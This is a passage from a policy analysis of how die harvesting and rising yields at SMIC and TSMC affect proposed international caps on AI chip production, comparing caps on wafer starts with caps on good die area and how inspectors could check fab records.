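Huawei harvested dies before it moved production to SMIC. The first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, has 32 cores on its main die. Huawei's *Atlas 300T Pro Training Card User Guide (Model 9000)* describes a card whose Ascend 910 has 30 cores. Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* places that card in the "Atlas training product" series, and the virtualization manual lists both 30-core and 32-core versions of that series.

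The 910B has more grades. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed technical documents and found at least four models with between 20 and 25 active cores. Other sources confirm parts of this. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing AI models, gives the 910B2 24 cores, and the default settings in Alauda's *How Ascend vNPU slicing works*, a guide to scheduling software, give the 910B4 20. CSET's performance formula is consistent with 20 cores for the 910B3. It multiplies 8,704 operations per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, so 20 cores at 1.8 gigahertz give 313 trillion operations per second, the 910B3's advertised figure.

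The number of cores on the 910B die is less certain. CSET, working only from documents, thought that the die might have 32 cores, with only 20 to 25 activated because of SMIC's low yields, or that Huawei might have designed a die with fewer cores to save wafer area. Die photographs published by a hardware analyst known as Kurnalsalts suggest that the die has fewer than 32 cores, though it is larger than the original 910's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that the die appears to have 25. If so, a 24-core model has one spare core and a 20-core model has five.

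CSET also believes that Huawei cut the top model, the 910B1, from 25 cores to 24. A 25-core model can use only dies on which every core works, so the change would have let Huawei sell as 910B1s many dies that it previously had to downgrade or reject. Huawei seems to have made the same cut to the 910C, which contains two 910B dies. Documents for its top model first listed 50 cores and later 24. CSET concluded that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the 910B's level, but *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) and *StrataCL* (2026) both describe 24 cores on each of the chip's two dies, so the 24 was probably a count per die.

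| Product | Cores on the die | Cores switched on | Share switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server board version | 144 | 132 | 92% |
| H100, PCIe card | 144 | 114 | 79% |
| Ascend 910, full version | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Ascend 910, reduced version | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Ascend 910B1, original version | 25 (apparently) | 25 | 100% |
| Ascend 910B1, later version, and 910B2 | 25 (apparently) | 24 | 96% |
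| Ascend 910B3 and 910B4 | 25 (apparently) | 20 | 80% |
| Ascend 910C, each die | 25 (apparently) | 24 | 96% |

### How many dies do spare cores save?

A worked example shows how much harvesting can add. The illustrative die has the 910B's area of 665 square millimetres, and its 25 equal cores fill 60% of that area. Killer defects fall at random with a density of 0.14 per square centimetre, and any defect outside the cores kills the die.

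Each core covers about 0.16 square centimetres, so it has 0.022 killer defects on average. Under the Poisson formula, a core works with probability e^(−0.022), or 97.8%, and fails with probability 2.2%. The rest of the die covers 2.66 square centimetres and has no killer defects with probability e^(−2.66 × 0.14), or 68.9%.

The number of failed cores follows the binomial distribution. The chance that exactly i of the 25 fail is:

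P(i) = C(25, i) × 0.022^i × 0.978^(25 − i)

C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose i cores out of 25. The formula gives 0.978^25, or 57.2%, for no failures. For exactly one failure it gives 25 × 0.022 × 0.978^24, or 32.3%, with the factor of 25 included because any of the cores could fail. The chance that at most one core fails is the sum of the two, 89.5%. The chance that at most five fail is almost exactly 100%.

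A usable die also needs the area outside its cores to be free of defects, so each of these chances has to be multiplied by 68.9%:

- If no core may fail, 0.689 × 0.572 = 39% of dies are usable. These are the flawless dies.
- If one core may fail, 0.689 × 0.895 = 62% are usable.
- If five cores may fail, 0.689 × 1.00 = 69% are usable.

On a wafer with 80 gross dies, the averages are as follows.

| State of the die | Share of gross dies | Dies per wafer |
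|---|---|---|
| All 25 cores work | 39.4% | 31.5 |
| 24 cores work | 22.3% | 17.8 |
| 23 cores work | 6.0% | 4.8 |
| 20 to 22 cores work | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| Defect outside the cores | 31.1% | 24.9 |

The first spare core saves about 18 dies per wafer, but the next four together save only about six. More spares would save practically none, because nearly all the dies still lost have a defect outside the cores.

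The result is sensitive to the assumption that cores fill 60% of the die. CSET reports that each core on the original Ascend 910 measures 1.9 by 3 millimetres, so its 32 cores fill about 40% of the die. With 40% in the example, 54% of dies would be usable with one spare core and 57% with five. However, the example is too strict in treating every defect outside the cores as fatal. Chip designers commonly build spare rows and columns into caches, and the H100 works without part of its cache and one of its memory connections.

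Clustered defects make harvesting a little less valuable, because a die that has one defect is more likely to have several. In the previous section's negative binomial model, with α at 2, about 47% of dies are flawless, 65% are usable with one spare core and 71% with five.

At a defect density of 0.14, only about a tenth of the usable dies have fewer than 24 working cores and would have to be sold as 20-core models. Yet Huawei has two 20-core models. It may sell few of them, or SMIC's defects may be denser or more tightly clustered than in the example. Huawei may also disable working cores to save power or to fill orders for a cheaper product. There is no public data on sales by model that would settle this.

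### Three ways to count the same wafer

Suppose the maker of this die sells a 24-core model and a 20-core model, so it can sell every die with at least 20 working cores. An agreement could count only flawless dies at their full area, every saleable die at its full area, including any disabled cores, or every saleable die at its enabled area, which is the full area minus the area of the disabled cores.

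| Counting rule | Dies counted per wafer | Area counted, in square cm | Silicon that can compute but goes uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only flawless dies, at full area | 31.5 | 210 | About 24 dies with 20 to 24 working cores |
| Every saleable die, at full area | 55.1 | 367 | Rejected dies that would run at a lower grade |
| Every saleable die, at enabled area | 55.1 | 354 | The same rejected dies, and about 48 working cores that the maker has disabled |

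(The 210 differs from the 213 of the previous section only because that figure used a yield of exactly 40%.)

Counting only flawless dies misses the most. The 24 uncounted dies go into the same products as the counted ones, and most of them perform identically because the maker switches off cores in every flawless die to leave 24 active. The flawless dies have 757 of the wafer's roughly 1,300 active cores, or 58%.

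The word "flawless" would also need a careful definition. If it means a die sold with everything switched on, no H100 would count, because Nvidia sells none with all 144 SMs enabled. If it means a die in which testing found no fault, the count depends on test results for parts that the product may never use. If every chip is sold with 24 cores switched on, the maker would have little commercial reason to test the last core thoroughly.

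Counting every saleable die at full area avoids this problem because nobody needs to know how many cores are active, but the total then depends on which models the maker sells. If the maker sold only the 24-core model, about six dies per wafer with 20 to 23 working cores would go uncounted, and the total would fall from 367 to 328 square centimetres. Adding the 20-core model would raise the total by 12% with no change in wafers or defects.

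In the example, counting only enabled area makes little difference, although it sounds more precise because a disabled core does no computing. Faulty cores account for about five square centimetres per wafer, and disabling working cores to fit the two grades removes another eight. The rule also has a weakness. If the maker disables those working cores through firmware (software stored on the chip) instead of permanently breaking a connection, it could switch them on later and add computing power that the count had left out.

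Enabled area is also a poor measure of lost performance. A 20-core die in the example loses 20% of its cores but only 12% of its area. For the original Ascend 910, CSET's measurements imply that switching off two cores removes 6% of the cores but only 2.5% of the area. If an agreement's count is meant to reflect performance, it would be better to count active cores and clock speeds instead of area.

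Of these rules, counting every saleable die at full area best suits a cap on good die area. It misses less than the other two, and it needs only the number of dies that pass and the size of the die. Its weakness is that the maker sets the standard for which dies are saleable. A later section discusses how inspectors could check that standard.

### Harvested dies may already be in the published yields

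Published yields rarely come with the number of cores a die needs to count as good. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, calculates the overall yield of a single-die chip by multiplying the share of defect-free dies by the yields of the wafer, packaging and test steps. None of these four factors separately accounts for dies that work with a part switched off. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling* calculates both a baseline yield and an "effective yield under redundancy". A company has good reason to track the effective yield, because it determines how many chips it can sell, and a company source who mentions "the yield" may well mean that one.

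An outsider who mistakes an effective yield for a baseline yield will underestimate the defect density. In the example, 62% of dies are usable with one spare core. An analyst who took that as the share of flawless dies would use the Poisson formula to calculate a density of 0.07 defects per square centimetre, about half the true 0.14. Making the same mistake with the 69% would give 0.06. The error would also affect estimates for other products. At 0.07, the analyst would expect 75% of the Ascend 950's smaller dies to be flawless, but the true figure would be 57%.

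The example can also test CSIS's guess that the Financial Times's 40% yield for SMIC included degraded dies, while the 20% from CSIS's sources left them out. At a defect density of 0.24, 20% of the example's dies would be flawless and 40% would have at least 24 working cores. One process could therefore have produced both figures, if the 40% counted every die fit for a 24-core chip. The close match depends on the assumption that cores fill 60% of the die. If they filled 40%, the share with at least 24 working cores would be 33%. The result still makes CSIS's explanation more credible, and it suggests that SMIC's defect density was nearer 0.24 than 0.14.

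This affects the comparison with TSMC too. CSIS's 41.5% for Nvidia's dies in 2020 is a share of defect-free dies, so it should be compared with SMIC's 20%, not the 40%. The 60% estimate for the H100 is more ambiguous because the chip can have 12 or more dead SMs. If the 60% refers to dies that Nvidia can sell, and if SMs also fill 60% of the H100's die, TSMC's defect density could be as high as 0.16 instead of the 0.06 calculated earlier. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70% yield for the 910B by 2027 also looks less ambitious if it is an effective yield. In the example, 69% of dies are usable at a density of 0.14, so SMIC would not need to match TSMC.

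### Dies that are too slow or use too much power

Some dies fail with no broken parts. Transistors vary slightly across a wafer and between wafers, so one die may not reach the target clock speed at the permitted voltage, and another may reach it but draw too much power. The worked example leaves these failures out, so the real share of saleable dies would be lower than 69% unless the maker had grades for slow dies as well.

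Huawei may have such grades. The 910B3 and 910B4 both have 20 active cores, but CSET puts their clock speeds at 1.8 and 1.65 gigahertz respectively, and their advertised performance is 313 and 280 trillion operations per second. Huawei's documents are inconsistent on both speeds, so CSET inferred the likely ones from the performance figures. The 910B4 also has 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 64. Huawei could be using it to sell slow dies or dies with a faulty memory connection, or simply to serve buyers who want a cheaper chip.

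If a maker lowers the clock speed in the specification or raises the power limit, slow dies that failed last year become good without further work in the fab. Lowering the required number of cores has the same effect. CSET believes Huawei cut the 910B1 from 25 cores to 24. If so, any stored dies with exactly one dead core became fit for the top model. For every 1,000 wafers in the example, that would be about 17,800 dies with a combined area of 11.8 square metres, on top of the 21 square metres of flawless ones.

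A cap on good die area would therefore need a rule for stored rejects that later become saleable. If the agreement counts dies only once, at wafer sort, the maker could fail borderline dies in a year when the cap is tight and sell them after loosening the specification. If it counts them when their grade changes, the maker's total could jump in a month when it started no wafers. If it applied Scher and colleagues' rule for broken chips, every reject would count until it was certified as destroyed, and the example wafer would initially count as 532 square centimetres.

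## What does each cap permit, and what happens when yields rise?

In this example, a fab makes only Ascend 910B dies and prints 80 gross dies of 665 square millimetres on every wafer. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the fab scraps no wafers and that everyone agrees which dies are good. Under a cap of 10,000 wafer starts a month, the fab can print 800,000 dies a month. At a yield of 20%, the bottom of the range of outside estimates for SMIC, 160,000 of them are good, with a total area of about 106 square metres. This scale is realistic. Zafar reports that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to run 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips, and the baseline scenario of Patel and colleagues gives Ascend at most 20,000.

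The agreement could instead limit the fab to 106 square metres of good die area a month. At a 20% yield, this allows the same production as the cap on wafer starts, but as the yield rises, the cap on wafer starts allows more.

| Die yield | Wafer cap: starts | Wafer cap: good dies | Wafer cap: good area, in square metres | Good-area cap: starts | Good-area cap: good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
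| 20% | 10,000 | 160,000 | 106 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 40% | 10,000 | 320,000 | 213 | 5,000 | 160,000 |
| 60% | 10,000 | 480,000 | 319 | 3,333 | 160,000 |

All figures are per month. When the yield rises to 60%, output triples without breaching the wafer cap. The good-area cap keeps output constant, so by then the fab has to stop making AI dies on two-thirds of its lines. The example holds the process constant because equal areas of silicon from different processes do not have equal computing power. Epoch AI puts the transistor density of SMIC's N+3 at half that of TSMC's N3P.

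Under a wafer cap, rising yields can increase a fab's output only until yield reaches 100%. A fab that starts at 20% yield can multiply its output by at most five, and one that starts at 60% can increase it by at most two-thirds. The choice of unit therefore matters most for fabs with the lowest yields.

A wafer cap that covers every wafer on SMIC's advanced lines, including those for phone chips, could also let AI chip production rise without any change in yield. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity at 7nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call the estimate conservative. If a cap froze the total at 60,000 when AI dies were using 20,000, SMIC could triple its AI production by giving up phone chips. Chinese phone makers could have their chips made elsewhere, since TSMC already makes the processors that Oppo and Xiaomi design. A cap on AI wafers alone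 would prevent SMIC from making this switch, but it would depend on the fab's own records.

### Equal caps for two countries

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover fabs with very different yields. In the next table, country A's fabs have a 60% yield and country B's have 20%. Both countries make the same die on the same process under the same cap.

| | Country A (60% yield) | Country B (20% yield) |
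|---|---|---|
| Good dies a month under a cap of 10,000 wafer starts | 480,000 | 160,000 |
| Wafer starts a month needed to fill a cap of 106 square metres | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| Good dies a month under that cap | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Good dies a month if both countries withdraw after B's yield reaches 60% | 160,000 | 480,000 |

Equal caps on wafer starts let B produce a third as much good die area as A. Equal caps on good die area let both produce the same amount, but B needs three times as many production lines to do it. Once B's yield has caught up with A's, B can use those lines to make three times as many dies as A if the agreement collapses.

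Scher and colleagues worry most about this kind of breakout. They consider the spread of chipmaking equipment more dangerous than the spread of chips, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for many. They are especially concerned that a country could join the agreement, build up an AI chip industry and then leave. A good-area cap would give a country with poor yields a legitimate reason to build that industry.

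The last row of the table assumes that A has only the 3,333 starts of capacity that it needs, but the side with the better yields also has far more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and that Huawei will produce 1.5 million. If negotiators set equal good-area caps near Huawei's current production, TSMC would have to stop making AI chips on most of its AI lines on the first day, and the largest reserve of spare capacity would be in Taiwan. A Chinese negotiator could fairly point out that B's advantage would appear only if A dismantled its spare lines or permanently put them to other uses.

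### Do yields rise fast enough to matter?

Yields can rise on a new process. TSMC had reduced the defect density of its 7nm process to 0.09 per square centimetre only three quarters after volume production began, according to AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm*. At that density, 55% of 910B dies would be flawless. TSMC's learning has not slowed since. Two quarters before mass production, its 2nm process had a lower defect density than its 3nm, 5nm and 7nm processes had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*.

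A more recent example is Intel's 18A process, whose yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). If he meant that each month's yield was 7% to 8% higher than the last, yields would double in nine or ten months. If he meant percentage points, they were rising faster still, but couldn't do so for long. In its comments on the second quarter, Intel (2026) attributed higher-than-planned output to better yields, shorter cycle times and more wafer starts. A cap on starts would have limited only the last of these.

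Both companies have EUV machines. The evidence on SMIC is weaker. Wccftech quotes a Financial Times report that yield doubled in about a year. That would move the example fab from the first row of the first table to the second, but it may only reflect a looser definition of a good die. Reports of a 20% yield for Cambricon's largest dies came more than a year after the first reports of 20% for the 910B. Tom's Hardware points out that even if SMIC gives Cambricon more wafers, yield will determine how many chips it gets. TrendForce describes SMIC's N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China.

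The growth in output also depends on whether the maker already sells dies with a core switched off. If SMIC's defect density fell from 0.24, the level implied by CSIS's 20%, to the 0.09 of TSMC's 7nm process, the share of flawless 910B dies would rise from 20% to 55%, a factor of 2.7. With one spare core, as in the previous section's example, the share of usable dies would rise from 40% to about 75%, a factor of 1.9, because the fab would already be selling many of the dies that better yields would make flawless.

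Negotiators can therefore reasonably plan for the number of flawless dies to double over a few years, although SMIC may not have achieved this yet. Tripling the number would take a defect density below 0.08, which is lower than TSMC's 7nm process achieved in those first three quarters. CSIS doubts that SMIC can match TSMC's best 7nm yields without EUV.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the wafer cap as yields rise. The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft are annual, so the Executive Council could revise them. But the Council acts by consensus, so a country with rising yields could block the cut. The other members would also need that country's yield figures to know how large a cut to ask for.

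### Would the spare lines be ready?

Under a good-area cap, a fab needs fewer lines for AI dies as yields rise. The spare lines could give the owner breakout capacity, but not if the owner scraps them or lets them decay.

SMIC has run well below capacity before and later filled most of its lines. It used 68.1% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2023 and an average of 75% over that year, while its net profit fell by more than 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The company cut prices to find customers, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was using 93.7%. These figures cover the whole company, though, including older lines that are cheaper to keep than advanced ones. SMIC's advanced equipment may also be harder to maintain, given reports that foreign suppliers are reluctant to service it.

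There is no sign that SMIC would leave advanced lines idle by choice. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that demand for AI-related chips such as controllers and power chips had grown faster than expected and that the company had reallocated capacity to meet demand from Chinese customers. Many of those chips use older processes and wouldn't fill an advanced line, but phone processors would.

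A good-area cap makes that switch easy. Inspectors can tell the two kinds of die apart at wafer sort, so an agreement can exempt phone dies. When the example fab reaches a 60% yield, it has 6,667 spare wafer starts a month. At the same defect density, those wafers would produce about 2.8 million good phone processors a month, or 33 million a year. Some of the buyers could be the Chinese phone companies that now rely on TSMC. The lines would pay for themselves, their engineers would stay in practice, and their machines would need no restarting, so they would give a government planning to withdraw excellent breakout capacity.

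Beijing might pay for the lines even without such customers. According to TrendForce, central and local governments are pressing key chipmakers to expand domestic output. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, although its AI chips were not yet profitable.

Even with spare lines, a fab that starts extra AI wafers the day its government withdraws will get the first dies from them about three months later. The dies also need memory, and Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip.

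A wafer cap is not necessarily safer than a good-area cap for a fab that already exists. Suppose the example fab's yield is 20% in the first year of an agreement, 40% in the second and 60% in the third, and that its government then withdraws. By then, the fab would have made 11.5 million good dies under the wafer cap, against 5.8 million under the good-area cap. In the fourth year, the wafer-capped fab would make another 5.8 million, because it has no spare lines and could not exceed the rate the cap had allowed. The other fab would make only about 4.8 million, because of the three-month delay. At the end of that year, the country would have 17.3 million good dies under the wafer cap and 10.6 million under the good-area cap.

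For the same plant, the good-area cap leaves a defector with less silicon than a wafer cap does, and it gives other governments about three months before production jumps. It is more dangerous only if it leads a country to build more plant than a wafer cap would have allowed. The agreement could address that by restricting new lines separately. Scher and colleagues partly do this by requiring consent for equipment transfers, but their draft rule doesn't limit the lines that a country equips with its own machines.

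The extra dies made under a wafer cap are also easier to watch than spare production lines, because the draft requires almost all AI chips to sit in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. But fabs are few, large and well known too, so the difference is probably small.

### What each cap rewards

A company under a wafer cap can only increase its output by getting more from each wafer. At 10,000 starts a month, each extra percentage point of yield gives the example fab 8,000 more good dies a month. Under the good-area cap, a rise from 40% to 41% gives it no extra dies and only saves about 120 wafer starts a month. The company would still benefit from lower costs, but if it had more orders than it could fill, it would much prefer the extra dies. A good-area cap also slows learning directly, since the fab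 runs fewer AI wafers as it improves. It is hard to say how much slower learning would be, because the fab's engineers would also learn a good deal about the same process from making phone chips.

The two caps also favour different designs. TechInsights describes a Chinese strategy of smaller dies and advanced packaging, which could also include doubling SMIC's wafer production. A wafer cap would block the doubling and make the smaller dies more valuable. At a defect density of 0.24, switching from the 910B's die to the Ascend 950's would roughly double the good area from the same wafers, even if the fab did not improve. Under a good-area cap, the same switch would roughly halve the number of wafers needed to reach the cap.

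Spare cores have a similar effect. In the previous section's example, one spare core doubles the share of usable dies at this density, so a designer under a wafer cap has a strong reason to include it. A good-area cap that counts each saleable die at its full area also counts the disabled core, though that core is only 2.4% of the die in the example.

The more important response to a good-area cap would be to fit more computing into each counted square centimetre. Designers can do this by moving other functions onto separate dies, which the cap may not cover. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips put their input and output circuits on separate dies, which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. Nvidia is also moving some of the circuits that control memory into the bottom layer of the memory stack, and claims that this leaves 25% more area for computing on the main die. Designers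 would have the same incentive under a wafer cap if the separate dies came from older production lines that the cap leaves out.

A good-area cap also gives the fab a reason to underreport its yield. If its true yield is 40% and it reports 20%, it can run 10,000 wafers a month, declare 160,000 good dies and hide another 160,000. Under a wafer cap, the fab gains nothing by lying about its yield after the agreement takes effect. To hide the same number of dies, it would have to hide 5,000 wafer starts a month.

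A wafer cap does give a country a reason to understate its yield before the cap is set. Suppose negotiators want to limit a country to about 160,000 good dies a month, and they ask its fab for the yield to convert that limit into wafer starts. If the fab says 20% when the yield is really 40%, they will allow 10,000 starts a month and the country will make 320,000 good dies. Published estimates would not expose the lie, since they cover that whole range. Negotiators need the yield figure only when they set the cap, but an error in it lasts as long as the cap does.

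### Which unit would each side want?

Neither government has proposed a cap, so any account of their negotiating positions is an inference from the arithmetic. Each side's preference depends on whether the caps are equal or based on what each country already makes.

| How negotiators set the caps | Better for the country with poor but rising yields | Better for the country with high, steady yields |
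|---|---|---|
| The same number for both | Good die area | Wafer starts |
| Each country's current production | Wafer starts | Good die area |

If the caps are equal, China could argue that good die area is the only fair unit because it gives both sides the same amount of working silicon. American and allied export controls are part of the reason SMIC's yields are low, so equal wafer caps would make the effect of those controls permanent by treaty. The United States could answer that the disadvantage is temporary, and that good-area caps would let China run several times as many wafers and keep those production lines when its yields improve. It could add that a wafer cap doesn't require SMIC to disclose its yields.

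If caps were set at current production, the two countries would swap positions. China could propose wafer starts as the simple option, since the industry already counts them, and China's output could double or triple within the limit as its yields rose. The United States would want good die area, because its suppliers' yields are already high, and a fab at 60% yield has much less room to grow than one at 20%.

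Under a good-area cap, China would have to let foreign inspectors see how well SMIC's process works, and they could learn from the data how effective the export controls are. If the Chinese government cared more about keeping this secret than about output, it might accept a wafer cap on poor terms, even when a good-area cap would allow it more silicon.

The country with poor yields also has to guess how fast they will improve. If SMIC's yield for large dies stays near 20%, as the Cambricon figure suggests it might, a wafer cap at current production would leave China no room to increase its output of good dies.

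### In 2026, memory may be the tighter limit

Both caps limit logic dies, but AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which China is short of in 2026. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies have been using up their stockpiles since. If memory runs out first, neither cap affects the number of finished chips.

Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 on the memory available for each model. About 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that China makes in volume. Another 320,000 are 950DTs with high-bandwidth memory, 240,000 using Chinese memory and 80,000 using smuggled memory. The remaining 430,000 are 910Cs, which use up the stockpile and some memory smuggled in 2025.

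On these figures, the 950s alone would not reach either of the example's caps. With two dies in each chip and 80% of packages surviving assembly, Huawei would need about 2.7 million good dies a year to make them. At defect densities of 0.14 to 0.24, that would take between 2,700 and 4,100 wafer starts a month, below the cap of 10,000. The dies would have a total area of 89 square metres a month, below the cap of 106.

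Some of the 910C's dies could come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. If SMIC had to make all of them as well, total starts would rise to between 5,500 and 9,700 a month, still within the wafer cap, but the good area would reach 149 square metres, well over the good-area cap. The two caps were equivalent for 910B dies at a 20% yield, but they differ for this mix because the 950's smaller dies give more good area per wafer. SMIC would exceed the good-area cap if it made more than about 30% of the 910C's dies. These figures cover only Huawei and assume that SMIC makes the 950 with a defect density like N+2's.

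The shortage may already have left Huawei with a large stock of unused dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies that year, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips, which would need about 1.5 million dies, some of them from TSMC. On those forecasts, Huawei would have finished the year with at least a million surplus dies. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, attributes a lower estimate to the same research firm, of up to 1.5 million dies and 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which would still leave Huawei with many more dies than it could use. He may have combined figures for different years or used another edition, because in the September report, 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of 910Cs that Chinese memory could support in 2026.

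A country with a stock of dies could increase its chip output quickly after withdrawing from the agreement, without starting any new wafers, if it could get memory. Both caps would count dies made during the agreement, the wafer cap as wafers and the die-area cap at wafer sort, but neither would count dies that existed before the agreement began.

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than design capability. They don't compare it with memory, so their claim is compatible with Epoch AI's view that memory is the main constraint. Wafers may be the limit for smaller companies while memory is the limit for Huawei; TrendForce, for instance, identifies SMIC's capacity as a threat to Cambricon's growth. If so, a cap would have some effect even in 2026, mostly on the companies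 that already struggle to get wafers.

The memory shortage is likely to ease, though the timing is uncertain. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, was preparing limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, with yields of only 20% to 30%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Yields at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, were around 70%. After CXMT's quarterly results at the end of October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found no Chinese manufacturer able to make high-bandwidth memory in volume. That makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese supplies look optimistic. Mass production of HBM3E could begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Epoch AI's model projects that CXMT's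 wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory will grow from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. If so, a cap that did not limit production when governments signed it could begin to do so in 2027 or 2028.

The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires monitoring of memory fabrication. Negotiators could cap memory as well, but they would face the same choice of unit. If CXMT's yields rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, a fixed number of memory wafers would give nearly three times as many usable stacks.

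## How could a count of wafer starts be checked?

A fab's software tracks each wafer through hundreds of steps, so the fab knows how many it has started. Outsiders' estimates of China's advanced production, however, differ by a factor of more than two. An agreement that capped wafer starts would need inspectors to close that gap. It would help them greatly that a wafer takes about three months to finish, because a fab that secretly started 5,000 wafers a month would always have about 15,000 of them on the premises. Deciding which wafers the cap covers would be harder, and so would finding undeclared production lines.

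### What outsiders know now

In February 2026 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that China was starting fewer than 20,000 wafers a month on 7nm- and 5nm-class processes and hoped to reach about 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares this with two other estimates. SemiAnalysis had modelled SMIC alone as approaching 50,000 a month in 2025. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for the whole country that year, but it included 22nm and 28nm processes, so its figure for 7nm-class lines would be considerably lower. SemiAnalysis's own report, by Patel and colleagues, gives 45,000 for SMIC at the end of 2025. Industry sources told CSIS of a target of 50,000.

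The sources may disagree partly because Nikkei's figure describes production, while Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, which a fab may not fill. An estimate of output based on machine purchases would also have counted wafers that SMIC couldn't make. Zhao Haijun of SMIC told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but still lacked the machines that go with it, so the new equipment might not form production lines in 2026.

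Output doesn't show which estimate is right either. The 2.5 million Ascend dies that Patel and colleagues expected from SMIC in 2025 would take about 6,500 wafer starts a month at a 40% yield and 13,000 at 20%. Both are below Nikkei's 20,000, though 13,000 would leave little capacity for phone processors.

SMIC's accounts report only company-wide shipments, not a breakdown by process, and they use 8-inch equivalents, a unit that converts wafers of different sizes by area. A 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 units whether it carries 7nm-class chips or much older ones. Zhao also said that SMIC would add capacity for about 40,000 more 300 mm wafers a month during 2026. That is at least twice Nikkei's figure for all of China's advanced production, but Tom's Hardware expects much of the new capacity to go to older processes.

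By the end of 2026, a national count would also have to include Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. It can now make 7nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by then, according to a Reuters report cited in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

These estimates are too imprecise to set a cap. If negotiators froze China's production at 50,000 wafer starts a month when it was really 20,000, China could multiply its production by two and a half without breaking the agreement.

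### The records inside a fab

The main record is in the manufacturing execution system, the software that runs the factory. It gives each lot of wafers a number and a route, sends transport robots to take it to the next machine, loads the recipe there and logs the time. It also records when engineers split a lot, repeat a step or throw wafers away. An inspector with a complete and accurate copy of its database could count a year's starts in an afternoon. But the fab owns the database, and could keep a second one for secret lots or enter AI wafers as phone chips.

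Other records are useful mainly because a forger would have to change all of them consistently.

| Record | What it proves | Who holds it | How a fab could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot-tracking software | When each lot started, where it is and what happened to it | The fab | Run lots outside the system or mislabel them |
| Identity mark on each wafer | Which wafer is which, so that nobody counts one twice | The wafer maker and the fab | Buy unmarked wafers or copy marks |
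| Exposure logs | Which mask printed which wafer, and when | The fab, and sometimes the machine's maker | Edit the logs or use an undeclared machine |
| Mask records | Which products the fab can print and how often it used each mask | The fab or an outside mask maker | Make a second set of masks |
| Blank-wafer purchases | The most wafers the company could have started on all its lines | Wafer makers and customs offices | Buy through another company or use old stock |
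| Scrap reports | How many wafers left the line unfinished | The fab | Report good wafers as scrap |

The identity marks are codes that a laser engraves on each wafer, following standards from SEMI, the industry's trade association. Readers along the production line use them to identify the wafer. A lithography machine, or scanner, prints the circuit through patterned plates called masks. Each product needs its own set of several dozen masks, and a set for an Ascend die can't print a phone processor. Fabs already track how often they use each mask because masks collect contamination and need cleaning. These records therefore show how many wafers of each product a fab has printed, while silicon purchases don't show which products the wafers were used for.

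Blank-wafer purchases are the weakest of the six. SMIC buys 300 mm wafers for both old and new processes, every fab uses many as test wafers, and China has its own wafer makers, whose books would also need checking. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a fab spreads on a wafer before each exposure, is a better material to track. Japanese companies make most of the kind that advanced lines use, and it expires within a year or so, which limits stockpiling. However, 28 nm lines use it too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tracking materials and parts as only moderately feasible, with one to three years of preparation, and doubts whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

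A fab could also rewrite its records shortly before an inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a safeguard for data-centre traffic that would also work here. The operator's equipment calculates a short digital fingerprint of each batch of data and sends inspectors only the fingerprint. If inspectors later ask to see a batch that has been altered, it will no longer match its fingerprint. A fab could send a fingerprint of its lot database every day without revealing anything about its process. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to detect later changes to the records, but not data that was false when first entered.

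### From exposures to wafers

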